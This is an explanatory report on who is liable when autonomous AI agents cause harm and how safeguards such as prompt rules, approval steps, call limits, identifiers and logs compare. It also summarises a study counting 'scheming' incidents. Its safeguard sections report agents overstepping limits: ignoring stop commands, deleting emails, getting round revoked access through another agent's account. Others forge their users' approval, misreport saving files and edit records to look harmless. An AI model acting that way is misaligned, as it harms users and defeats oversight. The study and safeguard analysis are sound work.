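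Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, according to the passage of the decision that McCarthy Tétrault quotes. The tribunal member wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate entity. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Many accounts report that the airline itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in the quoted passage the tribunal member is describing what the airline's argument implied.

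The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It came from an online tribunal that hears claims of up to C$5,000 (AHBL, *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*). Bridges (2024, *Air Canada’s Chatbot case*) compares the tribunal to a small claims court. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, wrote to colleagues that the decision was low-level and analysed the problem only superficially (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). McCarthy Tétrault regrets that the ruling explains so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so a company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might do better.

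Moffatt's case also differs from the doctor's on the facts. Moffatt was a customer who relied on the airline's own website, and the tribunal based the airline's duty of care on that commercial relationship. The doctor has no relationship with the London firm and never relied on its email. She can use only the tribunal's rejection of the idea that software is responsible for its own actions, and the older cases already support her on that point.

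### Suing the operator for libel

English libel law gives her the strongest claim. She must prove that the firm published the statement to someone else, that it referred to her, and that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. Two charities dropped her, which is good evidence of harm. The firm would have the burden of proving that the statement was true, which the public medical register makes impossible.

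The doctor does not have to show that anyone meant to harm her or was careless about the facts. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a fictional churchwarden named Artemus Jones. A barrister with that name sued and won £1,750, although the newspaper insisted that it had not meant him. Her case is easier because the agent's email was about a real person.

The firm's best defence is that it did not publish the email, because nobody there read it before the agent sent it. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), the High Court refused to hold internet providers liable for their customers' postings, because a publisher must be knowingly involved in publishing the words. But those providers only carried other people's messages, whereas the firm set the task, supplied the mailbox and wanted charities to read the results. The firm would probably lose this argument, although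 the law is not settled for software that writes its own text.

An email that bounces does not count as published, because it reached nobody. If this agent made up most of its addresses, as the AI Village's agents did, her claim would cover only the few messages that arrived, and she would need the firm's logs to learn who received them. In England, she would normally have only one year to sue for libel.

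American law requires more. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private individual generally has to prove the defendant was at least negligent about the truth. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A well-known doctor would find this very hard to prove, because nobody at the firm had read the statement.

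The correct register entry in the agent's own record might not help her prove malice. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove malice, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was. Under this test, operators are better off not reading what their agents write, though a court might consider it reckless to ignore repeated warnings.

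Data protection law gives her another claim. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can seek compensation for damage, including distress, that an organisation caused by breaking the regulation, for instance its accuracy rule. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a claimant must show actual damage but that the damage need not be serious. Britain has kept a similar right.

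### Suing the operator for negligence

Negligence matters more when an agent causes physical harm, for example by giving a patient the wrong dose. The claimant must prove that the operator owed her a duty of care, that the operator's conduct fell below a reasonable standard, and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates.

In England, the doctor would probably fail to establish a duty of care. Courts there rarely make people pay for carelessly damaging a stranger's income or reputation, partly because such claims would bypass the defences in libel law. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords let a man sue over a careless job reference, but the company that wrote it had a working relationship with him.

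She would have a stronger case on foreseeability. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents have put operators on notice that agents exceed their instructions. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, so an operator takes on the risk that its agent will act unpredictably. This argument is persuasive because, after the AI Village's false claims about Heifer, an operator can hardly be surprised when an agent with an email account makes something up about a real organisation or person.

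How much supervision is reasonable depends on what the agent writes. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that checking the register takes two minutes, or £1 of an employee's time, and that one in every 100 such statements by the agent is false. If a false statement costs a doctor £40,000, the expected loss is £400, so the check is worthwhile. One check would also have covered all 300 emails, because they repeated the same statement. A wrong opening time might cost someone £5, which at the same error rate gives an expected loss of 5 pence, too little to justify a £1 check. On these assumptions, reasonable supervision means having an employee check any accusation against a named person before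 the agent sends it, but not read every email.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars an operator from using the defence that the AI acted on its own. The section applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, so it covers both the firm and its developer if the doctor sues in California.

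The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which examined the bill for California's senators in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Its only example of an attempt was Moffatt. The law therefore bars the argument before it can succeed. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI had behaved, so the legislature amended the bill in September 2025. Defendants may still offer evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on the fault of others. The London firm could not argue that the agent did it, but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would confuse two doctors, or that the developer was more to blame.

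These arguments come close to the banned one, and judges will have to tell them apart. They differ because foreseeability concerns what people knew and did. The law also doesn't create a new claim, so the doctor must still prove libel or negligence in the ordinary way.

### The developer and the new EU product liability rules

Suing the developer for libel is less promising. Its model composed the sentence, but the developer did not choose the subject or the recipients and did not know about the doctor. English courts have not settled whether a developer in that position is a publisher. If the doctor sued the developer for negligence, she would have the same difficulty showing a duty of care as she would against the operator.

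Product liability does not depend on fault. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

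The directive also makes the claim easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect likely existed or that it likely caused the harm. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, and it is not liable if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That exception would hardly help here, since developers have known for years that language models produce false statements.

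Several companies can be liable for one agent. PYMNTS notes that contracts between an AI vendor and its business customers do not bind consumers, and the directive forbids companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another company made the model. If the model was the defective part, the injured person can usually claim the full amount from either company. A business that builds an agent for its own commercial use can also count as its manufacturer. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

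The rules would be of little use to the doctor, even if she worked in the EU, because they compensate only certain kinds of damage:

| What the agent caused | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Lost fees from patients the charities stopped sending | No, this is purely economic loss |
| A damaged reputation | No |
| A leak of her private details | No, but data protection law may |
| Diagnosed depression that affects her general health | Possibly, including income lost through the illness |
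| Deleted patient appointments | No, because she used the data for work |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them free of charge |

The directive's exclusion in the fifth row covers data that a person uses even partly for work. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering data used exclusively for professional purposes.

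Even if the doctor became ill, the developer could reply that the harm came from a sentence, and the directive does not treat information as a product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the EU's highest court applied the old rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The doctor would answer that the software did more than contain a false sentence, because it also sent it to 300 charities. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction when she let a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed over the design of its app but not over the ideas its chatbot expressed.

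The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Agents already on sale by then stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a modification if it created new risks the manufacturer had not foreseen.

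Each country also has to pass its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. An injured person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, she would have to persuade a judge to interpret the old law in line with the directive, or sue the state for being late.

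### The email provider

The company that supplied the mailbox is the least likely of the three to be liable. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it from liability for what other people write. In Europe, the Digital Services Act governs the liability of intermediaries (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A service that only transmits messages is generally not liable for their content, but one that stores them can lose its protection if it knows that something is unlawful and leaves it up. English law is similar.

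The doctor would therefore have to prove that the provider knew about the false statement and could have done something about it. A complaint could show that the provider knew. But by then the emails would be in the charities' inboxes, where the provider of the firm's mailbox usually can't remove them, and all it could do is close the account.

These protections fit a neutral carrier, but they fit a company such as iLands less well because it also runs the agents, gives them their addresses and benefits when they sell something. In the AI Village, Google supplies the Gmail accounts and also develops Gemini, one of the models that write the emails. Section 230 would probably protect Google as the carrier of an email from Claude. If Gemini wrote the email, the doctor could argue that Google helped to create the statement, and Section 230 does not protect a company that does so.

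### Rulings, settlements and lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

The best-known American rulings on false statements by AI concern chatbots that answered users' questions, not agents that contacted outsiders. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, the journalist quickly realised that the answer was false, and Walters had proved neither negligence nor harm.

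Most of these reasons would not help the London firm. Its email presented the claim as a finding, the charities had not agreed to any warnings, and two of them believed it. OpenAI could still defend itself with evidence of its efforts to reduce errors. A disclaimer at the bottom of the email might help the firm a little, but a charity that read "AI can make mistakes" would not learn from it that this particular accusation is false.

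In August 2025 Meta settled a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol. The settlement shows that such a claim can be worth something to a claimant with a large audience, but it binds only Meta and Starbuck.

Two American states have brought broader lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida's attorney general relies on product liability or negligence, according to PYMNTS. California filed its case on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California's allegations concern hacking rather than false statements by agents, but if a court held that poor monitoring breached a duty to outsiders, people harmed by agents in other ways could try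 to use its reasoning.

### Proposals for changing who pays

**Strict liability for operators** would make the firm pay whether or not it had been careless. The argument for it is that the firm chose to use the agent, gained from it and could have limited it, while the doctor could do none of these things. English libel law already comes close to this, so the change would matter most in America and for harms other than libel. The best objection is that private users can't inspect a model and might owe more than they own because of one badly worded request. A legislator could meet much of this objection by applying the rule only to businesses. Another objection, from Blycha and colleagues, is that without a way to manage and insure the risk, strict liability could discourage people from using agents at all.

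**Duties on developers** would put responsibility on the companies best able to test agents and build in approval steps. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with agents have renewed calls for such rules. By late October, the centrist parties allied with the Commission's president had split over whether to revive them, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

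The charger comparison is only partly fair. A charger has one purpose, but an agent's developer can't foresee every task an operator will give it or see what the operator connects to it. Forcing developers to pay for all harm would leave operators with little reason to be careful. A duty limited to the developer's own choices, such as the default settings and logs, avoids much of this problem.

**Compulsory insurance** would ensure that there is money to compensate victims, as it does for cars. If there were 80,000 agents, roughly the number on iLands, and one in 10,000 caused a loss of £50,000 each year, the losses would total £400,000 a year, or £5 per agent.

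8 claims × £50,000 = £400,000, or £5 per agent

But agents do not fail independently, because nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on the same three model families. If a faulty update made just 1% of these 80,000 agents cause the same loss, there would be 800 claims worth £40 million, 100 times what the insurer had expected. Insurers also have little data on how often agents harm anyone. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard American policy wordings to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A government that made insurance compulsory might have to cap or share the largest losses.

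**Registration** would link every agent to a person responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal registry that allows an agent's authority to be revoked, and want organisations to deal only with registered agents. They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. One objection is that the operators most likely to cause harm will not register, and their agents could still email charities, which accept messages from anyone. A registry could also expose people with good reasons for anonymity, and it wouldn't settle who pays for harm. But Adrian Barnett could at least have used one to find out who was behind the request for his data.

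**Legal personality** would let the doctor sue the agent itself. Companies are a precedent, since they are legal persons without being human. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, expects that society may come to treat agents first as artefacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. For now, he holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it.

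Of the five proposals, making the agent a legal person offers the doctor least, because a victim can collect only what the defendant owns. The agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier had $4.75 in its wallet. If that agent were the only defendant, its operator could keep the profits and leave victims with almost nothing to collect, which California's law is meant to prevent. Legislators could require agents to hold capital or insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on operators without creating a new legal person.

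### When nobody can find the operator

The doctor has to know that the firm exists to bring any of these claims against it. But the email might have been sent in the name of an invented research group, just as "Michael Chen" wrote for a news site with no named owner.

She would start with the mailbox provider, which may have a phone number, a payment card or an internet address. In England she could seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 case, which requires a company innocently involved in a wrong to disclose who committed it. In the United States she could sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the provider. If the agent paid for anything through x402, a cryptocurrency exchange may know who put money into its wallet. The search fails if the operator gave false details everywhere. If the agent registered the account itself, the details may never have belonged to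 anyone.

Some researchers want agents to work without a human sponsor. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes giving agents their own wallets and identities that they issue themselves. Xu accepts that nobody can sue such an agent, and relies instead on contracts in code that hold a payment until the work is done, and on reputation scores that fall when an agent misbehaves. These safeguards could protect someone who trades with the agent, but they don't help the doctor, who never agreed to a contract and gains nothing from a lower score.

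Hit-and-run accidents raise the same problem. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that a woman could not sue the unknown driver who had hit her car, because she had no way of notifying him of the claim. British victims of such drivers can instead apply to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, a fund that motor insurers pay for. The companies that sell agents and models are the obvious contributors to a similar fund for people harmed by agents. They would reasonably object that careful companies would be paying for harm caused by careless ones, but insured drivers already pay for accidents caused by uninsured drivers.

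The EU directive allows but does not require countries to set up such schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody is liable or the company responsible is insolvent. A scheme limited to the kinds of damage the directive covers would again leave out the doctor's lost fees. The directive's rule for shops may be a better model. If an injured person can't identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU, a shop that sold the product becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within one month. Legislators could apply the same rule to platforms that host agents. A platform would then have a strong reason to check who its users are before their agents write to anyone. The rule would not cover someone who runs free agent software on a home computer.

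The doctor may want a correction more than money. American law generally stops email providers from handing over the text of messages in a civil case, but it does not protect the recipients' addresses in the same way. If a court ordered the provider to disclose the addresses, she could write to the charities herself, even if nobody found out who had started the agent.

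## Approval, limits and identification: the safeguards compared

The doctor in the previous section could at best win damages after 300 charities had read a false accusation against her. Stopping the email would have served her better. Operators and developers can try to stop such emails with instructions in the agent's prompt, approval steps, or limits that other software enforces. Identification and logs seldom stop a message, but they help the person it harms find out who sent it and what happened.

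| Safeguard | What it would have done about the false email |
|---|---|
| An instruction never to name individual doctors | Prevented it, if the model followed the instruction |
| A person approves each message | Prevented it, if the person checked the medical register |
| A limit of ten new recipients a day | Kept it to ten charities on the first day, and delayed the last ones by a month |
| Identification and a log | Led the doctor to the firm and to every charity that received the email |

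### What the incident counts measure

Much of the evidence on these safeguards comes from cases in which one of them failed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counts such cases. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for AI systems that had pursued something their users did not want, hidden what they were doing, or both. They searched the social network X in four steps:

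1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with a word for deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the screenshots and gave each post a score out of nine. It gave 895 posts at least a five, meaning that the evidence was clear and an innocent explanation less plausible.
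4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers' joint verdict slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. This supports the scoring, but a screenshot can still be fake or misleading. Much of the evidence is also thin. Three-quarters of the incidents (516) got a five, the lowest qualifying score, which can mean that the behaviour was minor, the evidence was partial or the post was of doubtful credibility.

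The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319 during the study, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. Later figures are less steady. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 in the year so far, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the method stayed the same, July's count was slightly below that for the month to 12 March, and its near-doubling from June reflects a low June count as much as a high July one.

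The observatory counts an incident only if someone notices it, thinks it important and posts it on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that most of the people who did so in 2026 were software developers. The observatory therefore believes that its count is too low. It probably misses incidents involving the people agents contact most of all, because a receptionist, for example, hears a voice and never sees the agent's transcript.

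No one knows how many tasks agents completed without incident, so the count cannot give a failure rate. Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests that the popularity of OpenClaw may explain part of the rise, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that heavier use or closer attention could have contributed. The AI Incident Database (2026), which works from published reports, similarly warns that clusters in its records partly reflect what its editors happened to research. These collections are good evidence that a particular kind of failure occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

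### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the agent's prompt, such as the AI Village's rule against unsolicited email. It takes a minute to write and can set rules that ordinary software cannot easily check, such as "don't bother people who are grieving".

The weakness of a written instruction is that the model both reads it and decides whether it applies. Retell AI's *Guardrails & Safety*, a lesson for people who build phone agents, separates such instructions from rules that the calling platform applies. AgentCall, which supplies agents with phone numbers, includes the line "Confirm with the user before invoking them" in its instructions on tools that act in the real world. That line cannot stop a call if the model skips the question, even though it reads like an approval step.

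Models do not always follow such rules. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of its user's emails and continued despite several commands to stop. In another, a Gemini coding agent published code without the user's permission, which its instructions required.

A prompt can also fail because its writer didn't think to include a rule. In the study's highest-scoring incident, which scored eight out of nine, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released the prompt, and nothing in it explicitly directed the agent to do this.

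Eastern Eye describes a smaller case in Australia, where an OpenClaw agent got its user into a popular morning gym class by removing another member from the waiting list. It later apologised but could not restore the other member's place. Few people would think to forbid that in advance, so the member who lost her place had to rely on the agent working out the rule for itself, which a better model might do.

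AUTO-PSYCH's agent consistently followed the correct one of two contradictory rules, which is some evidence in favour of instructions. But that agent had a narrow task and a fixed template. An agent told to "market the site" has many more occasions to decide that a rule does not apply.

### Approval steps

An approval step works only if the agent stops at the right moment and the person then notices what is wrong. Suppose an agent stops before a share *s* of its harmful actions, and the person catches a share *c* of those. The share that gets through is:

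1 − *s* × *c*

In a hypothetical case, an agent stops for approval before 95% of harmful actions, and the person reviewing them catches 60% of those. This lets 43% of the harmful actions go through. If the agent always stopped, 40% would still go through. If the person caught 80% instead, 24% would go through, even if the agent still stopped only 95% of the time. A developer that reports only how often its agent stops therefore leaves out how often people catch the problems, which is also needed to judge the safeguard.

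Before release, developers can measure how often an agent asks for approval when it should, and publish the result in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The figure is useful only if it is reported separately for emails and purchases, and alongside the number of unnecessary requests, because an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. Product descriptions rarely explain when an agent will ask. Sacra's *ChatGPT Narrows Instinct's Edge*, an investment analysis, describes ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent, as able to "pause for user confirmation when needed". A recipient would want to know who decides when confirmation is needed, and whether emailing a stranger requires it.

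Instinct, a personal assistant from the American company Spear Street Technology, connects to its users' email, messages and calendars. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that it sent an email on one tester's behalf without prior consent. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, the founder says that transactions through Instinct are approaching $1 billion a year. Globes also reports that the assistant remembers a user's budget and favourite kind of hotel, so users don't have to repeat them. However, a preference that the user has forgotten stating can end up being treated as standing permission.

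Some agents have written the user's approval themselves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a case where Claude wrote a message approving its own changes to a website, put the site online and told the user he had written the message. Eastern Eye reports that other systems imitated their users' writing style for the same purpose. An approval typed into the conversation is therefore a weaker safeguard than ChatGPT Wallet's face or fingerprint scan, which the model cannot produce.

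Evidence on the person's half is indirect. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building a system that required a technology company's customers to accept each new version of its terms, and they spent a median of less than four seconds on the screen. The system could prove what each customer had accepted and when, but not that anyone had understood it. At Acutus, the median time from the first resolved problem to the last was 44 seconds per article.

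Neither figure measures how carefully people read an agent's drafts. Terms of service are long and nobody expects to negotiate them, whereas a two-line email sent in one's own name could embarrass the sender. People probably read the first few drafts properly. The risk is that they stop doing so by the fiftieth, after 49 harmless ones, so a study of approval would have to last at least that long.

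### Limits enforced outside the model: DialMCP

A limit enforced by separate software does not depend on the model's obedience or on anyone's attention. DialMCP, a phone service for AI agents, is an unusually detailed example. Gamut (2026) announced it on 29 July. A user's agent, which may be Claude or OpenAI's Codex, supplies a phone number and an objective. DialMCP then makes the call from the user's own number and returns a recording, a transcript and a summary. The company says that it enforces the following rules on its servers and that users cannot switch them off:

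- Every call opens with the statement that the caller is an AI assistant, whom it is calling for and that it is recording. If the other person objects, the agent apologises and hangs up.
- A user can make one call at a time, three an hour and ten a day, with no more than two a day to the same number.
- Calls take place between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. where the recipient lives, and DialMCP's website gives a maximum length of ten minutes.
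- If someone asks not to be called again, the number goes on a permanent list that applies to every user. People can also add their own number without opening an account.

All of this is the company's own account. The company says a separate check compares every transcript with the disclosure rule, but it names no outside auditor.

If the limits work as described, they rule out a project like the Guinndex. One DialMCP user would need most of a year to make Rachel's 3,000 calls:

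3,000 calls ÷ 10 calls a day = 300 days

Other services set much higher limits but require the recipient's consent first. HighLevel's *Voice AI Outbound Calling Compliance Checks* gives a maximum of 100 AI calls a day for each business location, and Patient Copilot's document of the same name gives 1,000. Both services check the business's identity and reject calls to anyone who hasn't opted in, currently through an online form.

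| Service | Daily limit | Time for 3,000 calls | Must the recipient agree first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialMCP | 10 per user | 300 days | No, but anyone can opt out |
| HighLevel | 100 per location | 30 days | Yes |
| Patient Copilot | 1,000 per location | 3 days | Yes |

Rachel could not have called any pubs under the opt-in rules, because none had filled in a form. A high call limit does little harm when everyone on the list has agreed to be called. For calls to strangers, DialMCP's low limit is the better protection, because it allows enough calls for a customer who wants a haircut but makes a survey almost impossible.

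Numerical limits also have weaknesses. DialMCP counts calls per user, so 300 users could together make Rachel's 3,000 calls in a day. The company does not make clear whether its limit of two calls to one number applies to all users combined or to each user. If it applies to each user, a popular restaurant could receive dozens of calls in an evening, much as Jeff Sebo received dozens of emails from different iLands agents. The restaurant's main protection would then be the shared opt-out list, which does not stop calls from other companies' agents.

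A limit also doesn't restrict what the agent says. Ten abusive calls count the same as ten polite ones, and a single email can ruin someone's reputation. DialMCP also screens the objective of each call, which may catch an openly abusive request but not a mistake the agent makes later. Similarly, a payment mandate can cap the price of a report but doesn't show whether its contents are true.

Platforms sometimes leave safeguards to the operator. Bland AI, which provides phone agents, leaves all four of its built-in guard rails off by default, according to its *Guard Rails* documentation. If an operator turns one on but attaches no action to it, the software records the violation and the call continues. That record may help the operator improve the agent, but it doesn't protect the person on the phone. It would be more sensible to turn the guard rails on and attach actions to them by default,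 because operators who never open the settings page are the most likely to need them.

An agent can also get around a limit that sits outside the model. In another incident described by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, an agent kept posting on the chat service Discord through another agent's account after an operator had revoked its access. An operator therefore has to apply the limit to every account and tool the agent can reach. DialMCP helps when an agent has no other phone line, because all its calls then have to go through DialMCP.

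### Agent identifiers and verifiable delegation

An agent can tell a recipient that it is an AI and works for Jane Smith, as EU law now partly requires, but a dishonest agent can say the same. An identifier that the recipient can check is more useful, because it would show which product and account sent the message, so that a complaint reaches someone who can act on it. DialMCP does a simple version of this by calling from the customer's own verified number, so the receptionist can call back and reach a person.

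Verifiable delegation adds proof of the agent's authority. The operator digitally signs a statement of what the agent may do, for example that it may ask caterers for quotes until Friday but may not place orders. The recipient's software can check that the operator signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. With such a statement, a caterer in Manchester would have known to phone before buying £1,426 of food, but a small caterer would need software to check it.

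Delegation establishes who sent the agent, but not the terms on which a service admits it. Kadaboina points out that a login can show that an agent may use a data service without showing whether it may store or share the results. *Anumati* proposes three linked records to address this. The service publishes its terms as separate machine-readable clauses. The agent responds to every clause and cannot use a function whose governing clause it disputes. Before each later action, the agent records which clause it considered, what it decided and why. If a market report's terms banned storing copies, the agent would then consider that ban before saving the file.

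Kadaboina checked the rules of this system with formal verification, a mathematical method that searches a design for contradictions, and wrote a working example with 35 tests. This is evidence that the design is consistent, but it does not show that a real agent would interpret a clause correctly. The agent also writes the reasons in the record, and its digital signature proves that nobody changed an entry after signing, but not that the entry was true. Signatures alone will not reveal changes if both sides agree to rewrite the records, so Kadaboina suggests optionally storing a fingerprint of each record with a third party.

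Few products seem close to this. Most of those in the AI Agent Index had no documented default disclosure to outsiders. Kadaboina cites the same index as showing that only six of the 30 products explicitly stated that their web crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, and that 16 made no clear statement on this. A company can follow a rule without mentioning it, so Kadaboina goes too far in reading these figures as a sign that agents will not honour subtler terms either. But a website owner has little to hold a company to if it has made no clear statement.

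### Why an agent's explanation is not a log

An agent's account of what it did can be false, although asking for one is the easiest way to investigate when something goes wrong. In a case that Business Insider reported in September 2026, Instinct gave a false explanation of how it had used a login code. Anyone relying only on that explanation would have been wrong about who had entered an account and how.

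When asked about its past actions, a model does not look them up unless a tool gives it access to them. It writes a plausible reply from the information in its context, which may be incomplete or include its own earlier mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files it had never written to disk, and the user lost the data. It also reports that Grok told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Such false accounts are a problem for users whether or not the model intended to deceive them.

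A log is a record that the program running the tools makes as the agent acts. For an email, it can show the recipient, the exact text, the time and who approved it. The agent should not be able to edit these entries. In the AISI tests, an agent changed its earlier activity on a public website to make it look harmless.

Even a good log shows what happened more reliably than why, because the reasons in it still come from the model. The log also has to be kept long enough to be available if someone sues. ColonistOne's detailed session logs disappear after 30 days, but an English libel claimant normally has a year to sue. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, commenting on the AISI case and earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, expects legal questions to depend increasingly on how organisations establish "authority, attribution, accountability, and evidence". A company that has kept only its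 agent's summaries will struggle to establish any of these.

DialMCP gives the recording and transcript of a call to the user, but its published description doesn't mention a copy for the person called. A receptionist who wants to prove that the agent accepted a cancellation fee may have to ask the user who disputes it for the evidence. Sending her the transcript on request would fix this and remind her that someone else has a recording of her voice.

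### Delay, privacy and small users

Each of these safeguards has a drawback for somebody. Approval takes time, and concert tickets may sell out while the agent waits for a sleeping user to respond. Limits also cause delay. A person comparing 50 clinics through DialMCP would need five days, even though no clinic would receive more than one call.

Identification reduces operators' privacy. A man who wanted to know what an addiction clinic charges could once have phoned from a withheld number without giving his name. DialMCP shows the clinic his number, tells it whom the call is for and keeps a recording. Instinct's users give up more privacy, since its terms let the company train models on their material permanently, and testers reported that it kept and summarised emails after they had revoked its access. A safeguard that requires users to give such a company more information protects recipients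 but leaves users with less privacy.

A numbered identifier would be a fair compromise for ordinary enquiries. The provider would know who the man is, the clinic would see only the number, and a court could order the provider to identify him if the agent did harm. The provider would need to protect its list of names, but the man already has to trust it with the call itself. Someone asking for unpublished data or placing an order should have to give a name, because the other side takes a risk by agreeing.

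These safeguards can put small operators at a disadvantage. A tenants' group that wants to ask 60 landlords about repairs could do it in six days with DialMCP, but could not do it at all on a service that requires every landlord to opt in first. HighLevel sets its limit per location, so a chain with 30 locations could call 3,000 of its customers a day. A large company can also afford staff to collect consent and review drafts. Bland AI reserves custom guard rails for customers on its enterprise plan, so a small clinic that wants its own rule has to pay for that plan or rely on the prompt.

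These drawbacks are easier to justify when each safeguard covers only what it does well. Suppose an agent drafts 100 emails a week, of which 90 are replies to people who wrote first and ten go to strangers. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes 200 minutes, and few people will still be reading closely at the end. Software can recognise a new address without judgement, so it can hold the ten emails to strangers for a person to check and send the replies automatically, which cuts the review to 20 minutes. It can recognise a payment just as easily. A false statement about a named doctor in one of the 90 replies is harder to catch automatically, so an operator whose agent writes about people's professional conduct will have to review every email.
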